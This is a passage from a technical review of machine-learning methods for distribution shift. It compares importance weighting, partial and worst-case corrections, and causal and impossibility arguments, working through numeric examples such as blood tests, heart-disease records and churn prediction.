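| Function | Error, ordinary patients | Error, rare condition | Squared error on the source | Squared error on the target |
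|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| B | 0 | 0.49 | 0.0096 | 0.2401 |

Least squares selects B because B's errors fall on patients who are rare in the source. At the target clinic, B's squared error is 24 times A's. More source data would only make the engineer more certain of choosing B. Amortila and colleagues use a similar pair of functions to prove that the amplified error can come arbitrarily close to C · ε², which is 0.25 here.

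Importance weighting would solve this problem if the engineer had unlabelled inputs from the clinic. The weights would be 25 for the rare condition and 0 for everyone else, and A would win easily. But Amortila and colleagues consider an engineer who knows nothing about the target in advance. They propose disagreement-based regression, which compares two functions only where their predictions differ by at least a threshold τ. For each candidate f, it finds the rival g that makes f look worst, and then it chooses the f whose worst comparison is best:

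min over f, max over g: (1/n) · Σ_i 1{ |f(x_i) − g(x_i)| ≥ τ } · [ (f(x_i) − y_i)² − (g(x_i) − y_i)² ]

The indicator 1{…} equals 1 where the functions disagree enough and 0 elsewhere. With τ set to 0.3 in the example, the method excludes ordinary patients because A and B differ by only 0.10 for them, so B's exactly correct predictions there don't count in its favor. For patients with the rare condition, A and B differ by 0.39, assuming both err in the same direction, and A has the smaller error. With enough data, B therefore loses to A by 0.04 × (0.2401 − 0.0100), or about 0.009, and A loses to no other function.

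This method removes C from the error due to misspecification, leaving a constant multiple of ε². However, the guarantee requires τ to be at least 3ε, and even with unlimited data it allows errors of up to 4ε at any input, or a squared error of 16ε². That improves on the worst case for least squares only if C is above about 16. An engineer may not know ε either, although Amortila and colleagues extend the method to that case.

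They also need the good function to be close to the truth at every input. If it is close only on average over the source distribution, its errors may all lie where the target inputs are. Then no method that must choose from the class can rule out amplification.

This result is a stronger objection to ordinary training than to leaving a model unchanged. Disagreement-based regression uses no target data or importance weights, and the engineer trains the model once and never adapts it. Someone who wants to avoid corrections could still choose a training method that guards against concentrated errors.

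### Misspecification with weights in 2025

Theoretical work on weighted methods has continued. In 2025, Liu and Guo analysed spectral algorithms, a family that includes kernel ridge regression and early-stopped gradient descent. The stopping time in gradient descent plays the same role as 1/λ in kernel ridge regression, so stopping sooner smooths more.

Liu and Guo use "misspecified" in a different sense from Gogolashvili and colleagues. In the earlier theorem, the class has a single best function for the target, which differs from the true function. Liu and Guo let the true function lie outside the class, but functions in the class can approximate it as closely as desired. How quickly the approximation improves depends on the smoothness of the true function. Their convergence rates depend on both this smoothness and how extreme the importance weights are.

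These results strengthen the case that weighting can work with an imperfect flexible model, but they don't show that such a model needs weights, because Liu and Guo did not analyse the unweighted fit. If the true function is just outside the model's class, the permanent bias that Gogolashvili and colleagues found need not arise, and whether the weighted or unweighted fit is better may depend on how much data the engineer has.

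### What doing nothing assumes

Anyone who relies on an unchanged model's probabilities in the target assumes that the shift left P(Y | X) the same. The theorems in favour of the unweighted fit all depend on this assumption or a close version of it. If the model is correct, using it unchanged gives exactly the covariate-shift answer.

In the earlier example of 10,000 films, the unchanged model made about ten times as many errors under label shift as the model corrected for it. An engineer who leaves the model unchanged because label-shift adjustment seems too speculative is therefore relying on another assumption, for which the films provide no better evidence.

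Leaving the model unchanged also assumes that it is accurate on the target inputs. In the kernel results, a limit on the importance weights ensures that the source contains enough examples of every kind of target input. If a hospital starts to treat children and the source has none, no such limit exists. A parametric model can still make good predictions for children, but only if the relation it learned from adults holds for them too. High accuracy on held-out source data is not evidence that it does. In the rare-condition example, the function with the lower source error was far worse at the target clinic.

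Harm here means doing worse than the unadapted model, so that model can never count as harmful, even when its probabilities are as far off as the pneumonia classifier's were at the NIH. Someone deciding whether to use a model at all also needs to know its actual risk on the target distribution.

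## The case for correcting only partly or only when safe

An engineer can apply a correction partly, or only when it is safe. Some methods weaken the importance weights, or compute them from fewer features, so that the weights add less variance. Others work out how badly the corrected model could perform, and keep the unadapted model unless the corrected one would do better even in that worst case.

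### Flattening the weights

The simplest partial correction raises every importance weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 every weight becomes 1, which gives the unweighted fit, and at λ = 1 the weights don't change. Powers in between shrink the largest weights the most. At λ = 0.5, for example, a weight of 100 becomes 10 and a weight of 4 becomes 2.

The earlier two-point example fits a line through the origin to y = x², and the target has many more inputs at x = 2 than the source. The target errors below assume unlimited data.

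| Power λ | Weights at x = 1 and x = 2 | Slope θ | Squared error on the target | Effective sample size of 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1.50 | 0.85 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 and 2 | 1.80 | 0.26 | 64 |
| 1 | 0.25 and 4 | 1.94 | 0.19 | 31 |

Half-strength weights achieve about 90% of the improvement that full weights do, with twice the effective sample size. With 100 source examples, half-strength weights have a lower expected error than full or equal weights when the noise in y has a standard deviation between about 3 and 9. Full weights are best with less noise, and equal weights are best with more. These limits follow from a large-sample formula in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*. The variance in that formula depends on the squares of the flattened weights, so it rises quickly with λ if some weights are large.

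If the mean of a normally distributed input moves by δ standard deviations, raising the importance weights to the power λ has the same effect as fully correcting for a shift of λδ standard deviations. When the mean moves by two standard deviations, full weights reduce the effective sample size of 1,000 examples to 18, while weights with λ = 0.5 reduce it to 368. But with λ = 0.5, the weighted training data are centred only halfway between the training mean and the target mean.

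### Averaging over several strengths

The best power depends on the noise and on how wrong the model is, and the engineer knows neither. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) therefore avoids choosing a single power. It estimates the importance weights, fits a linear regression at each of 11 powers from 0 to 1, and averages the 11 predictions. Each fit gets a share of the average. The shares cannot be negative, they add up to 1, and together they minimize

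D + φ · σ² · K

D is the average squared difference, over the target inputs, between the averaged prediction and the fully weighted one. σ² is the estimated noise variance, and K measures how much noise in the source labels moves those two predictions together.

D uses the fully weighted fit as a reference because that fit approaches the best line for the target with enough data. Minimizing D alone would always give full weighting the entire share. K counteracts this because the fully weighted fit is usually the noisiest. With φ = 2, the sum is approximately an unbiased estimate of target error, apart from a constant. The paper's other version sets φ = log n, which penalizes noise more heavily.

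The paper proves that if the model is misspecified, the excess error of the chosen average approaches that of the best possible average of the same fits, provided the importance weights have an upper limit and are estimated accurately enough. If the model is correct, it proves that the shares concentrate on fits with little or no weighting, provided φ grows with the sample size, which rules out φ = 2. Setting φ to log n can meet the conditions of both theorems, so the engineer doesn't need to know beforehand whether the model is correct.

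The paper also tests the method on US birth records. It uses a linear model of births in 2016 to predict the weights of babies born in 2024 from about 20 characteristics of the mother, the pregnancy and the baby. The table shows each method's squared error minus that of the best method in the same repetition, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, in thousandths of a squared kilogram.

| Labelled source births | Unweighted | Fully weighted | One power, chosen by weighted validation | Average with φ = log n |
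|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.17 | 14.23 | 11.00 | 10.31 |
| 100 | 2.61 | 3.49 | 2.34 | 2.17 |
| 150 | 1.13 | 1.83 | 1.05 | 0.77 |
| 200 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

Full weighting did worse than the unweighted fit at every sample size, while averaging always did better. But averaging improved the fit by less than one unit, and birth weights have a variance of about 250 units (a standard deviation of roughly half a kilogram), so the choice of method hardly mattered here. In simulations with a misspecified linear model, the unweighted fit did well when the labels were noisy and the source sample was small. Stronger weights did better as the noise fell, and the average stayed competitive throughout.

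Averaging protects against correcting by the wrong amount when the kind of correction is right. If the relation between a mother's health and her baby's weight changed between 2016 and 2024, however, the fully weighted fit is the wrong reference, and neither D nor K would show this.

### Weighting only what predicts the label

Importance weights are often extreme because of changes unrelated to the label. In the earlier example with 20 shifted inputs, weighting on all of them cuts 1,000 examples to an effective sample size of about 7. If only one of those inputs helps to predict the label, weighting on that input alone gives an effective sample size of 779 and corrects just as well for a model that uses only that input.

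Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, propose learning the relevant features from data. Their method has three stages, each with its own part of the data:

1. Train a network R on labelled source examples to compress each input X into a few features U = R(X) that keep the information about the label.
2. Train a classifier to separate source from target using only U, and turn its probabilities into importance weights.
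3. Fit the final predictor on U with these weights.

The method relies on U being sufficient, which means that once U is known, the rest of X says nothing more about the label. The new weight w(U) is the average of the original weights w(X) over all source inputs with the same U. For any fixed predictor that uses only U, with loss ℓ,

Var[ w(X) · ℓ ] − Var[ w(U) · ℓ ] = E_S[ ℓ² · Var( w(X) | U ) ]

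The right-hand side cannot be negative. Both weighted losses have the target risk as their mean, so weighting by U estimates that risk with equal or lower variance. The identity assumes that the engineer knows the true weights.

Weights are also easier to estimate when they depend only on learned features rather than on all the original inputs. Jiao and colleagues prove an upper bound on the excess risk that shrinks roughly as n^(−β/(2β+d)), where n is the sample size, d is the number of learned features and β is the smoothness of the relations. If the weights depend on all p original inputs, p replaces d. With β = 2, halving the bound takes about 6 times as much data for one feature and 4,096 times as much for 20 inputs.

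Sufficiency is a demanding condition. Suppose the hospital in the earlier mining town example records who used to be a miner. The probability of illness given the film and the mining history is then the same in both populations, so covariate shift holds. But if the network keeps the shadow and drops the mining history, the probability of illness for a patient with a shadow is 69% in the source and 23% in the target. Covariate shift no longer holds for the compressed features, and no weights based on the shadow alone can fix this. Jiao and colleagues include a term for such mismatches in their general bound, but their main convergence rate requires exact sufficiency. They also prove that, under covariate shift, features sufficient in the source are sufficient in the target, so source labels can provide evidence about sufficiency, although not about covariate shift itself.

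Their experiments cover six datasets and four versions of the method. The version with weights based on learned features had the highest accuracy on all six. On Moon, a synthetic dataset, its accuracy was 91.1%, compared with 84.8% for learned features with no weights and 81.6% with weights based on the original inputs. These experiments also used flattened weights, whereas the theorems describe unflattened ones.

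Jiao and colleagues' method did much worse against an unadapted network when both were pretrained. They tested object recognition on images from four sources, training on three and using the fourth as the target. With images from Amazon as the target and networks starting from random parameters, their method reached 76.6%, compared with 59.2% for an unadapted network. With parameters pretrained on ImageNet, their method reached only 85.9%, compared with 95.8% for the unadapted network, which also did better on two of the other three targets. These experiments compare complete training procedures, so the correction weights may not have caused the loss, but pretraining clearly helped far more than the correction did.

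### Two chances to get the estimate right

The correction by Kato and colleagues, which combines estimated importance weights ŵ with a flexible model f̂ of the label, is doubly robust: as noted earlier, only one of the two estimates has to be right. To fit a simpler model g, it minimizes

source average of ŵ(X) · [ (Y − g(X))² − (f̂(X) − g(X))² ] + target average of (f̂(X) − g(X))²

If f̂ is right, the bracket averages to the noise variance at each input, which does not depend on g. Wrong weights then do no harm, and minimizing the last term gives the best g for the target. If the weights are right, the two terms with f̂ cancel and leave the ordinary importance-weighted risk, because the weighted source average of (f̂ − g)² equals its target average.

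The arithmetic is easier to follow if we use the same construction to estimate the average label in the target. In the two-point example, y is 1 at x = 1 and 4 at x = 2, and 80% of target inputs are at x = 2, so the true average is 3.4. Suppose f̂ wrongly predicts 2 and 3, which average 2.8 over the target inputs. With the right weights, the weighted average of y − f̂ on the source is 0.8 × 0.25 × (1 − 2) + 0.2 × 4 × (4 − 3) = 0.6, and adding this to 2.8 gives 3.4. If f̂ is right, there are no errors to add, so any weights give 3.4. But with this wrong f̂ and all the weights set to 1, the estimate is 2.2, which is further from 3.4 than the uncorrected 2.8.

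Double robustness protects against some errors in estimation, but not against a false assumption about what shifted. Suppose that y at x = 2 is 4 in the source but 1 in the target, so the true target average is now 1. An engineer who knows the source relation and the weights perfectly still gets 3.4, because both parts of the estimate assume that P(Y | X) is the same in the two populations.

Kato and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 source examples, 500 target examples and a quadratic true function. The table gives the mean squared error, of which about 1 is noise.

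| Fit | Linear model (misspecified) | Quadratic model (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 7.30 | 1.01 |
| Weighted | 3.82 | 1.02 |
| Doubly robust | 3.09 | 1.08 |

The correction helped the misspecified model and slightly harmed the correct one. Kato and colleagues attribute the harm to splitting the data to estimate the two parts. A flexible kernel regression without weights had an error of about 1.03. An engineer who can use such a model could make the predictions with it directly, so the doubly robust method is mainly useful when the final model has to be simple.

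### Planning for the worst weights or labels

Worst-case methods treat training as a game against an imaginary adversary. *Target contrastive pessimistic risk for robust domain adaptation* (2017) describes two from 2014. In one, robust covariate shift adjustment by Wen, Yu and Greiner, the adversary chooses the importance weights within the range that estimation error allows, and the engineer picks the model with the smallest error under the worst such weights.

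In the two-point example, suppose the engineer knows only that between 50% and 90% of target inputs are at x = 2. A slope of 1.8 minimizes the largest possible error, which is 0.40 and occurs when the share is 50%. Half-strength weights produce the same line. If the true share is 80%, the error is 0.26, compared with 0.19 for the exact weights, because the slope was chosen to guard against a 50% share. According to the 2017 paper, the method can be too conservative, because the worst-case weights can badly disrupt training. The method also still assumes that P(Y | X) is stable.

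In Liu and Ziebart's robust bias-aware classifier, an adversary chooses the probability of each label in the target. Without limits, it could assign every example to one class and make the problem meaningless. To prevent this, the method requires these probabilities to reproduce certain averages from the source data. If those averages have changed, for instance because a disease is more common in the target, the true target probabilities don't meet the requirement. The classifier also loses predictive power where the source has few examples.

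### Moving only when no labelling makes the result worse

Kouw and Loog remove the assumptions about how the two populations are related. Their 2017 method measures a correction directly against the unadapted model:

1. Train the unadapted model h_S on the source.
2. For a candidate model h, take its loss on each target input, subtract the loss of h_S on the same input, and average the differences.
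3. Let the adversary choose the label probabilities q that make this average as large as possible.
4. Select the candidate for which the worst average is smallest.

In symbols, for target inputs z₁ to z_m, the method solves

min over h, max over q: (1/m) · Σ_j [ ℓ(h(z_j), q_j) − ℓ(h_S(z_j), q_j) ]

The unadapted model is one of the candidates, and its difference from itself is 0. The selected model's worst average is therefore never above 0, and if no candidate gets below 0, the method keeps the unadapted model. The true labels are among the labels the adversary could choose, so the real difference cannot exceed the worst one. The calculation needs only the unadapted model's parameters, not the source data.

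Under squared loss, it is possible to beat a model under every labelling of the target data. Suppose labels are 0 or 1, and a straight line fitted to the source predicts 1.5 for a target patient far from the source data. Predicting 1 instead gives a lower loss whether the patient is healthy or ill. If the line had predicted 0.7, the adversary could set the patient's probability of illness to 0.7, and every other prediction would then have a higher expected loss.

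The least-squares version therefore keeps the unadapted model whenever some labelling of the target patients, where labels can be probabilities, would have produced the same fit. This is the case in the earlier shadow example, where the model predicts an 80% probability of illness with the shadow and 10% without, because the adversary can choose exactly these probabilities. Keeping the unadapted model, as the cautious method does here, avoids 642 extra errors per 10,000 patients if the shift is covariate shift but misses a reduction of 910 errors if it is label shift.

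The guarantee is only that target loss will not rise, which doing nothing would also achieve. The method can still fail by making no useful correction, so the guarantee need not conflict with the later review by Kouw and Loog, which concludes that every adaptive classifier fails on some problem.

A second version uses discriminant analysis, which fits a normal distribution to the inputs of each class. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood, which measures how well the model describes the target inputs as well as how well it predicts their labels. Kouw and Loog prove that this version's loss on the target sample is strictly lower than the unadapted model's, with probability 1, if the inputs are continuous and each class has more distinct target samples than there are features. The two losses could be equal only if the source and target inputs had exactly the same average.

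### The heart-disease test

Kouw and Loog tested the method in 2017 on records of heart patients from Cleveland, Budapest, Long Beach and Switzerland. They used each location as the source for each of the others, which gave 12 pairs. The populations differed in several ways at once. In Switzerland, 93% of patients had heart disease, compared with 46% in Cleveland. The Cleveland records were missing 6 measurements across 303 patients, while the Long Beach records were missing 698 across 200 patients.

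They also used selection bias to create an easier problem. In each of seven other datasets, they drew 50 source examples from a small region of each class, kept the class proportions the same, and used the whole dataset as the target. The comparison included kernel mean matching and transfer component analysis, which looks for features the two populations share. The table gives the mean AUC.

| Method | Selection bias (7 datasets) | Heart disease (12 pairs) |
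|---|---|---|
| Kernel mean matching | 0.696 | 0.514 |
| Transfer component analysis | 0.675 | 0.526 |
| Robust covariate shift adjustment | 0.677 | 0.578 |
| Robust bias-aware classifier | 0.579 | 0.528 |
| Cautious method, least squares | 0.680 | 0.730 |
| Cautious method, linear discriminant analysis | 0.698 | 0.712 |
| Cautious method, quadratic discriminant analysis | 0.695 | 0.654 |

Under selection bias most of the methods performed similarly, but on the heart records the competing methods did little better than chance on average. Kernel mean matching ranked patients worse than chance in five of the 12 pairs. The cautious least-squares version never scored below 0.605.

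The cautious version gained much of that lead by barely changing the unadapted model. In at least eight of the 12 pairs, the least-squares version had the same squared error as the unadapted model to three decimal places. In the rest the changes were small, such as from 0.642 to 0.638 when the source was Budapest and the target Cleveland. Kouw and Loog do not report the unadapted model's AUC, but in those eight pairs it was probably almost the same as the cautious version's. The test is therefore better evidence that the other corrections did harm than that cautious correction helped. The settings may also have hurt those other methods, since Kouw and Loog fixed the kernel width at 1 for both kernel mean matching and transfer component analysis instead of tuning it.

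The least-squares version moved much further under selection bias, where some unadapted models were very poor. On the Ionosphere radar dataset, it cut the squared error from 17.06 to 0.82. An error of 17.06 means that many predictions were far outside the range from 0 to 1, a fault the method can correct without knowing the labels. Even so, its AUC there was 0.731, below the 0.817 of kernel mean matching.

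Lower loss does not guarantee better classification, as the discriminant versions show. With Switzerland as the source and Long Beach as the target, the linear version reduced the loss from 494.9 to −54.5, almost matching the −54.7 of a model trained on target labels, but its AUC was only 0.546. Nearly all of the improvement came from describing where the target patients' measurements lie, which does little to distinguish the ill from the healthy.

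The error rate can rise even when the loss falls. Suppose a correction changes the predictions for two ill patients from 1.5 and 0.55 to 1.2 and 0.45. Their total squared error falls from 0.45 to 0.34, but with a cut-off of 0.5 the second patient is now classified as healthy. Kouw and Loog acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover the error rate. It also holds only for the target patients whose inputs the method used, although Kouw and Loog expect new patients to benefit too if that sample represents the target well.

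## Whether unlabelled data can show which correction is right

Every correction described so far assumes that some part of the distribution stayed the same, and so does leaving the model unchanged. Engineers often have only unlabelled target inputs to check that assumption. These inputs can sometimes rule it out but cannot confirm it, because corrections with very different results may fit them equally well.

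### Two explanations for the same test results

Suppose half the patients in the source are ill, and a blood test is positive for 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. Then 80% of the source patients who test positive are ill, compared with 20% of those who test negative. In the target, 32% of patients test positive, and nobody knows which patients are ill.

Under covariate shift, each test result still implies the same probability of illness, so the share of ill patients is

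0.32 × 0.80 + 0.68 × 0.20 = 39.2%

Under label shift, the test still flags 80% of the ill and 20% of the healthy. If π is the share of ill patients, then

0.80π + 0.20(1 − π) = 0.32

and π = 20%. Ill patients who test positive make up 16% of the target, which is half of all those who test positive. A positive test therefore implies only a 50% probability of illness, and a negative test implies 5.9%.

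Both explanations produce exactly 32% positive tests. A larger target sample would measure the 32% more precisely, but both would still fit.

A model that has learned the source exactly already predicts 80% and 20%, so the covariate-shift answer here is the unadapted model itself. The engineer has to choose between leaving it alone and adjusting it for label shift. The wrong choice adds this much to the squared error:

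0.32 × (0.80 − 0.50)² + 0.68 × (0.20 − 0.059)² ≈ 0.042

The cost is the same whichever explanation is false, because swapping the predicted and true probabilities does not change the squared differences.

| What really changed | Squared error, unadapted model | Squared error, adjusted for label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of inputs (covariate shift) | 0.160 | 0.202 |
| Class proportions (label shift) | 0.160 | 0.118 |

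A 32% rate of positive tests is also compatible with any probability of illness after a positive test and any probability after a negative one, so the true prevalence could be anything from 0% to 100%. The weaker assumptions described earlier also have to rule out most of these possibilities before they yield a prediction.

The same ambiguity arises in classifying gamma-ray sources. *Search for dark matter subhalos among unassociated Fermi-LAT sources* (2025) trains a classifier on sources that astronomers have associated with known objects and applies it to sources they have not. The features are distributed differently in the two groups, and in principle either covariate shift or label shift could be the reason.

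### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Even an engineer who knows that covariate shift holds may need further assumptions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied covariate shift and two other conditions that researchers had used to justify adaptation:

- **Similar inputs:** wherever two classifiers in the model's class disagree, the source and target inputs have nearly the same probability of falling in that region.
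- **A shared classifier:** some classifier in the class has a low error on both populations.

They proved that covariate shift does not guarantee success when combined with either similar inputs or a shared classifier. For either pair of conditions, any learning method and any sample sizes, some target labelling satisfies both conditions but gives the method at least a 50% chance of an error of 50% or more. Similar inputs and a shared classifier together do guarantee success, as earlier work had shown, and ordinary training on the source is then enough.

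The proof for similar inputs uses points along a line. Suppose there are 2,000 points, with the odd-numbered ones in the source and the even-numbered ones in the target. Each classifier predicts 1 to the left of some threshold and 0 to the right. Two such classifiers disagree only on an interval, and the numbers of odd and even points in any interval differ by at most one. The probability that the classifiers disagree therefore differs between source and target by at most 0.1 percentage points.

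In one example, all the source labels are 0, and the target labels are either all 0 or all 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no input occurs in both populations. The learner also receives the same data in both cases, since the target labels are hidden. A classifier that is wrong on 30% of the target in one case is wrong on 70% in the other, so its error is 50% or more in at least one case.

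A bound that Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) review in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* shows what is missing. Apart from sampling error,

target error ≤ source error + D + λ

Here D is the largest difference between the source and target probabilities of any region where two classifiers disagree, and λ is the lowest sum of source and target errors that a single classifier can achieve. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate D, but λ depends on the target labels. In the example, D is at most 0.001, while λ is 0 if the target labels are all 0 and about 1 if they are all 1.

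### When the same weights help and harm

Ben-David and colleagues also constructed a pair of problems in which importance weighting has opposite effects. With one choice of their parameter, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their labels are 1 below 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. The classifiers again predict 1 to the left of a threshold, so none of them fits all three intervals. The best threshold on the source is 0.7, which misclassifies only the tenth of inputs above 0.9.

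All the target inputs lie in that top tenth. Weighting makes the learner ignore everything below 0.9 and move the threshold to 1.

| Target labels | Error without weights | Error with weights |
|---|---|---|
| All 1, as covariate shift implies | 100% | 0% |
| All 0, because P(Y given X) changed | 0% | 100% |

Both rows have the same target inputs, and in each, some classifier does fairly well on source and target together. To prove that covariate shift and a shared classifier are not enough, Ben-David and colleagues put the source on the odd-numbered points in the top tenth and the target on the even-numbered ones. Covariate shift then holds in both, and no method can tell the rows apart.

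These target inputs never occur in the source, which violates the coverage condition for importance weighting. Ben-David and colleagues point out that the source could instead include every target point with a tiny probability, which would satisfy the condition. A large enough source sample would then include labels for those points, but for any given sample size the probability can be small enough to make this unlikely.

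The theorems therefore matter most when inputs rarely repeat. The blood-test example has only two possible inputs, and the source contains many patients with each, so assuming covariate shift is enough to determine the answer. Chest X-rays are almost never identical, so an engineer must also assume something about how labels vary between similar X-rays.

In a 2012 follow-up, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the required sample size can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of the sample can be unlabelled target inputs. Unlabelled data can therefore provably help an engineer use a correct assumption, but they cannot show that it is correct.

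### A recent result on joint shift

When the correct label is uncertain, a classifier can return several plausible labels, called a prediction set. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, require these sets to contain the true label for a chosen share of cases in every class. Listing every label always meets this requirement but is useless, so the researchers ask how small the sets can be.

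Suppose half the target films are sharp and half are blurred. In one possible target, 20% of patients with sharp films are ill and none of those with blurred films are. In a second, 20% of both groups are ill. The films look the same in both cases and contain no other information about illness. To cover 90% of ill patients in the first target, the sets need to include illness for only 90% of patients with sharp films, or 45% of all patients. In the second, they must include it for 90% of all patients.

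Han and colleagues prove this in general for targets where inputs and labels may shift together without restriction. They construct two targets that have the same inputs but need different thresholds for including a class. Without target labels, any method that meets the requirement in both, even a randomized one, must return needlessly large sets in one. The theorem does not rule out methods that correctly assume covariate shift or label shift, because either assumption excludes some of the possible targets.

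### A change in users or a fault in the data

Inputs can also change because the software that records them breaks. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, using a model that predicts which subscribers to a music streaming service will not renew (churn). They estimated the model's current F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged users who do leave) with recall, without current labels.

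One scenario simulated a behaviour change by including more users with low activity. Another simulated a failed data join, in which the software could not match a random half of users to their listening records and filled in zero activity for them. A third combined the two changes.

The study compared three ways to estimate the F1 score. The simplest assumes that the score has not changed. Importance weighting adjusts how much each past user, whose label is known, counts, so that the past users' recorded features match those of current users. Optimal transport pairs current users with past ones and carries over the past labels, assuming that the shift changed the recorded features but not the outcomes. The table gives the mean absolute error of each method's estimates over 30 draws.

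| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Importance weighting estimated performance nearly exactly after the behaviour change, but after the failed join it was less accurate than assuming no change. Optimal transport had the opposite pattern. When both changes occurred, assuming no change gave the smallest error. This may be because extra churners tend to raise the F1 score while missing data lowers it, so the two effects partly cancel. These are errors in estimating performance, not in a corrected model's predictions, but importance weighting relies on a stable P(Y | X) in both uses.

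The failed join makes importance weighting overestimate how many users leave, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 users, 100 are inactive and half of those leave, while 5% of the 900 active users leave, for a total of 95. If the join fails for a random half of users, 450 active ones appear inactive, and the data show 550 inactive users. Importance weighting applies the 50% risk to those 550 and the 5% risk to the other 450, so it predicts about 298 departures. That would be right if 550 users had really stopped listening, but only 95 users leave.

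### What the pipeline records can reveal

Many data systems log whether each join succeeded. In the invented example, the log would show 500 failures. Of the 500 users whose join succeeded, 50 would be inactive, the same 10% as before, so the engineer could conclude that activity had not changed. If 30% of them had been inactive, the engineer would know that behaviour had changed too. This comparison works only if the join fails independently of what the users are like.

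Leest and colleagues use such records to reproduce the fault in past data with known labels. They set activity to zero for the same share of past users, run the model on the altered data and measure its score. To account for a change in the population, they also weight the past users by features that the fault did not affect. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, modelling both the fault and the population change generally improved the estimates.

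Their main experiments assume that the engineer already knows each fault. In practice, logs cover only the parts of a system that someone chose to monitor. A recorded failure is good evidence of a fault, but a log with no failures is weaker evidence that the population changed. The weighting can also miss population changes that appear only in the affected features.

### Causal direction as a guide

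Knowing what causes what can make one explanation much more plausible. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the process by which a cause produces its effect does not depend on how common the cause is. For example, the basic machinery that splices genes may be the same across species even though their genomes differ.

If the input causes the label, P(Y | X) describes how the input produces the label. A change in the inputs then gives no particular reason to expect P(Y | X) to change, which favours assuming covariate shift. If the label causes the input, as in the earlier outbreak example, P(X | Y) describes how the label produces the input, which favours assuming label shift.

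If the input in this section's first example were exposure to a toxin instead of a blood test, the label-shift explanation would need an odd coincidence. The exposed share would fall from 50% to 32%, while the risk fell from 80% to 50% for exposed people and from 20% to 5.9% for everyone else, in exactly the combination that keeps P(X | Y) constant. With a blood test, the covariate-shift explanation needs a similar coincidence. Prevalence would fall to 39.2%, while the rate of positive tests fell from 80% to 65% among ill patients and from 20% to 11% among healthy ones.

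*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) concludes that when the input causes the label and there is no other evidence, it is often reasonable to assume that P(Y | X) is stable. Covariate shift is then a sensible default, but the causal direction does not prove that it holds.

Knowing the causal direction helps less when the label causes the input. If disease causes the appearance of a film, a change in the films could be due to the disease becoming rarer or to the hospital getting a new scanner. Schölkopf and colleagues need further assumptions, such as a particular form of noise, to distinguish a change in P(Y) from a change in P(X | Y). Knowing that the label causes the input is therefore a better reason to doubt covariate shift than to assume label shift.

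Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) also assume label shift for medical diagnosis in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. They associate the reverse structure, where the features influence the label, with outcomes such as time until an event, which require different models.

### When inputs include both causes and effects

Many datasets contain both causes and effects of the label. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) considers a chain in which some inputs cause the label and the label causes the others. If only the distribution of the causes changes, covariate shift holds for the full set of inputs.

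Suppose the blood test detects an illness caused by a dust. Of the people exposed to the dust, 70% are ill, compared with 10% of the rest. Two thirds of the source patients were exposed, but only one sixth of the target patients. Prevalence then falls from 50% to 20%, as in the label-shift explanation. In both populations, a patient who tests positive has a 90% probability of illness if exposed and 31% if not.

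The same change is covariate shift if the records include exposure and label shift if they include only the test. An engineer who records exposure can see in the unlabelled data that it has become rarer, which removes the ambiguity. A correct model that uses both exposure and the test result then needs no adjustment, provided the dust and the test work as before.

Dropping an input can also break the covariate shift assumption, as in the earlier mining example. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* proves that the assumption still holds only if the remaining inputs keep all the information about the label, whereas label shift still holds after any reduction of the inputs.

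Causal arguments can also fail because of how patients enter the data. Suppose a toxin makes 30% of exposed people ill, and a hospital admits every ill person but only a tenth of the healthy ones. Among exposed people in the hospital, 81% are ill. The input causes the label, but the shift from the general population to the hospital is a pure label shift because admission depends only on illness. Schölkopf and colleagues exclude hidden common causes from their analysis and note that selection can make both factors change. They also explain that data on two variables cannot show which causes the other without further assumptions, so the causal direction usually has to come from subject knowledge.

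### Evidence from other labelled populations

Labels from a third hospital can show which relationship stayed stable there. In the blood-test example, suppose 38% of patients at this hospital test positive. If P(Y | X) is the same as in the source, 80% of the patients who test positive are ill. If P(X | Y) is the same, 63% are. Labels for a hundred patients with positive tests would usually be enough to distinguish the two.

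An engineer who uses the result for the target must assume that the target differs from the source in the same way the other populations do. If ten hospitals differ only in prevalence, label shift is more plausible for an eleventh, but the eleventh may have a new testing machine. The churn example has the same problem over time, since user behaviour may change one month and a data join may fail the next. Other populations are most informative when the engineer knows why they differ and has reason to expect the same cause in the target.

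### Tests that can reject an assumption

Label shift has consequences that an engineer can check without target labels. The target inputs must be a mixture of the source's class distributions, as *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) describes. In the blood-test example, the share of positive tests must therefore lie between 20%, if everyone is healthy, and 80%, if everyone is ill. If only 10% of a large target sample tested positive, label shift could not be the whole explanation. Any share between 20% and 80% is consistent with label shift.

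More detailed inputs allow a stricter check. Suppose the test has three results, and the source frequencies are as follows:

| Patients | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Ill | 10% | 20% | 70% |

Under label shift, 20% of target patients must have a middle result, whatever the prevalence, so a share of 35% in a large sample would contradict label shift. If the share were 20%, label shift could still be false, because a new machine could turn some high results into low ones without changing the middle share. The engineer would then see fewer high results and mistake this for a fall in prevalence.

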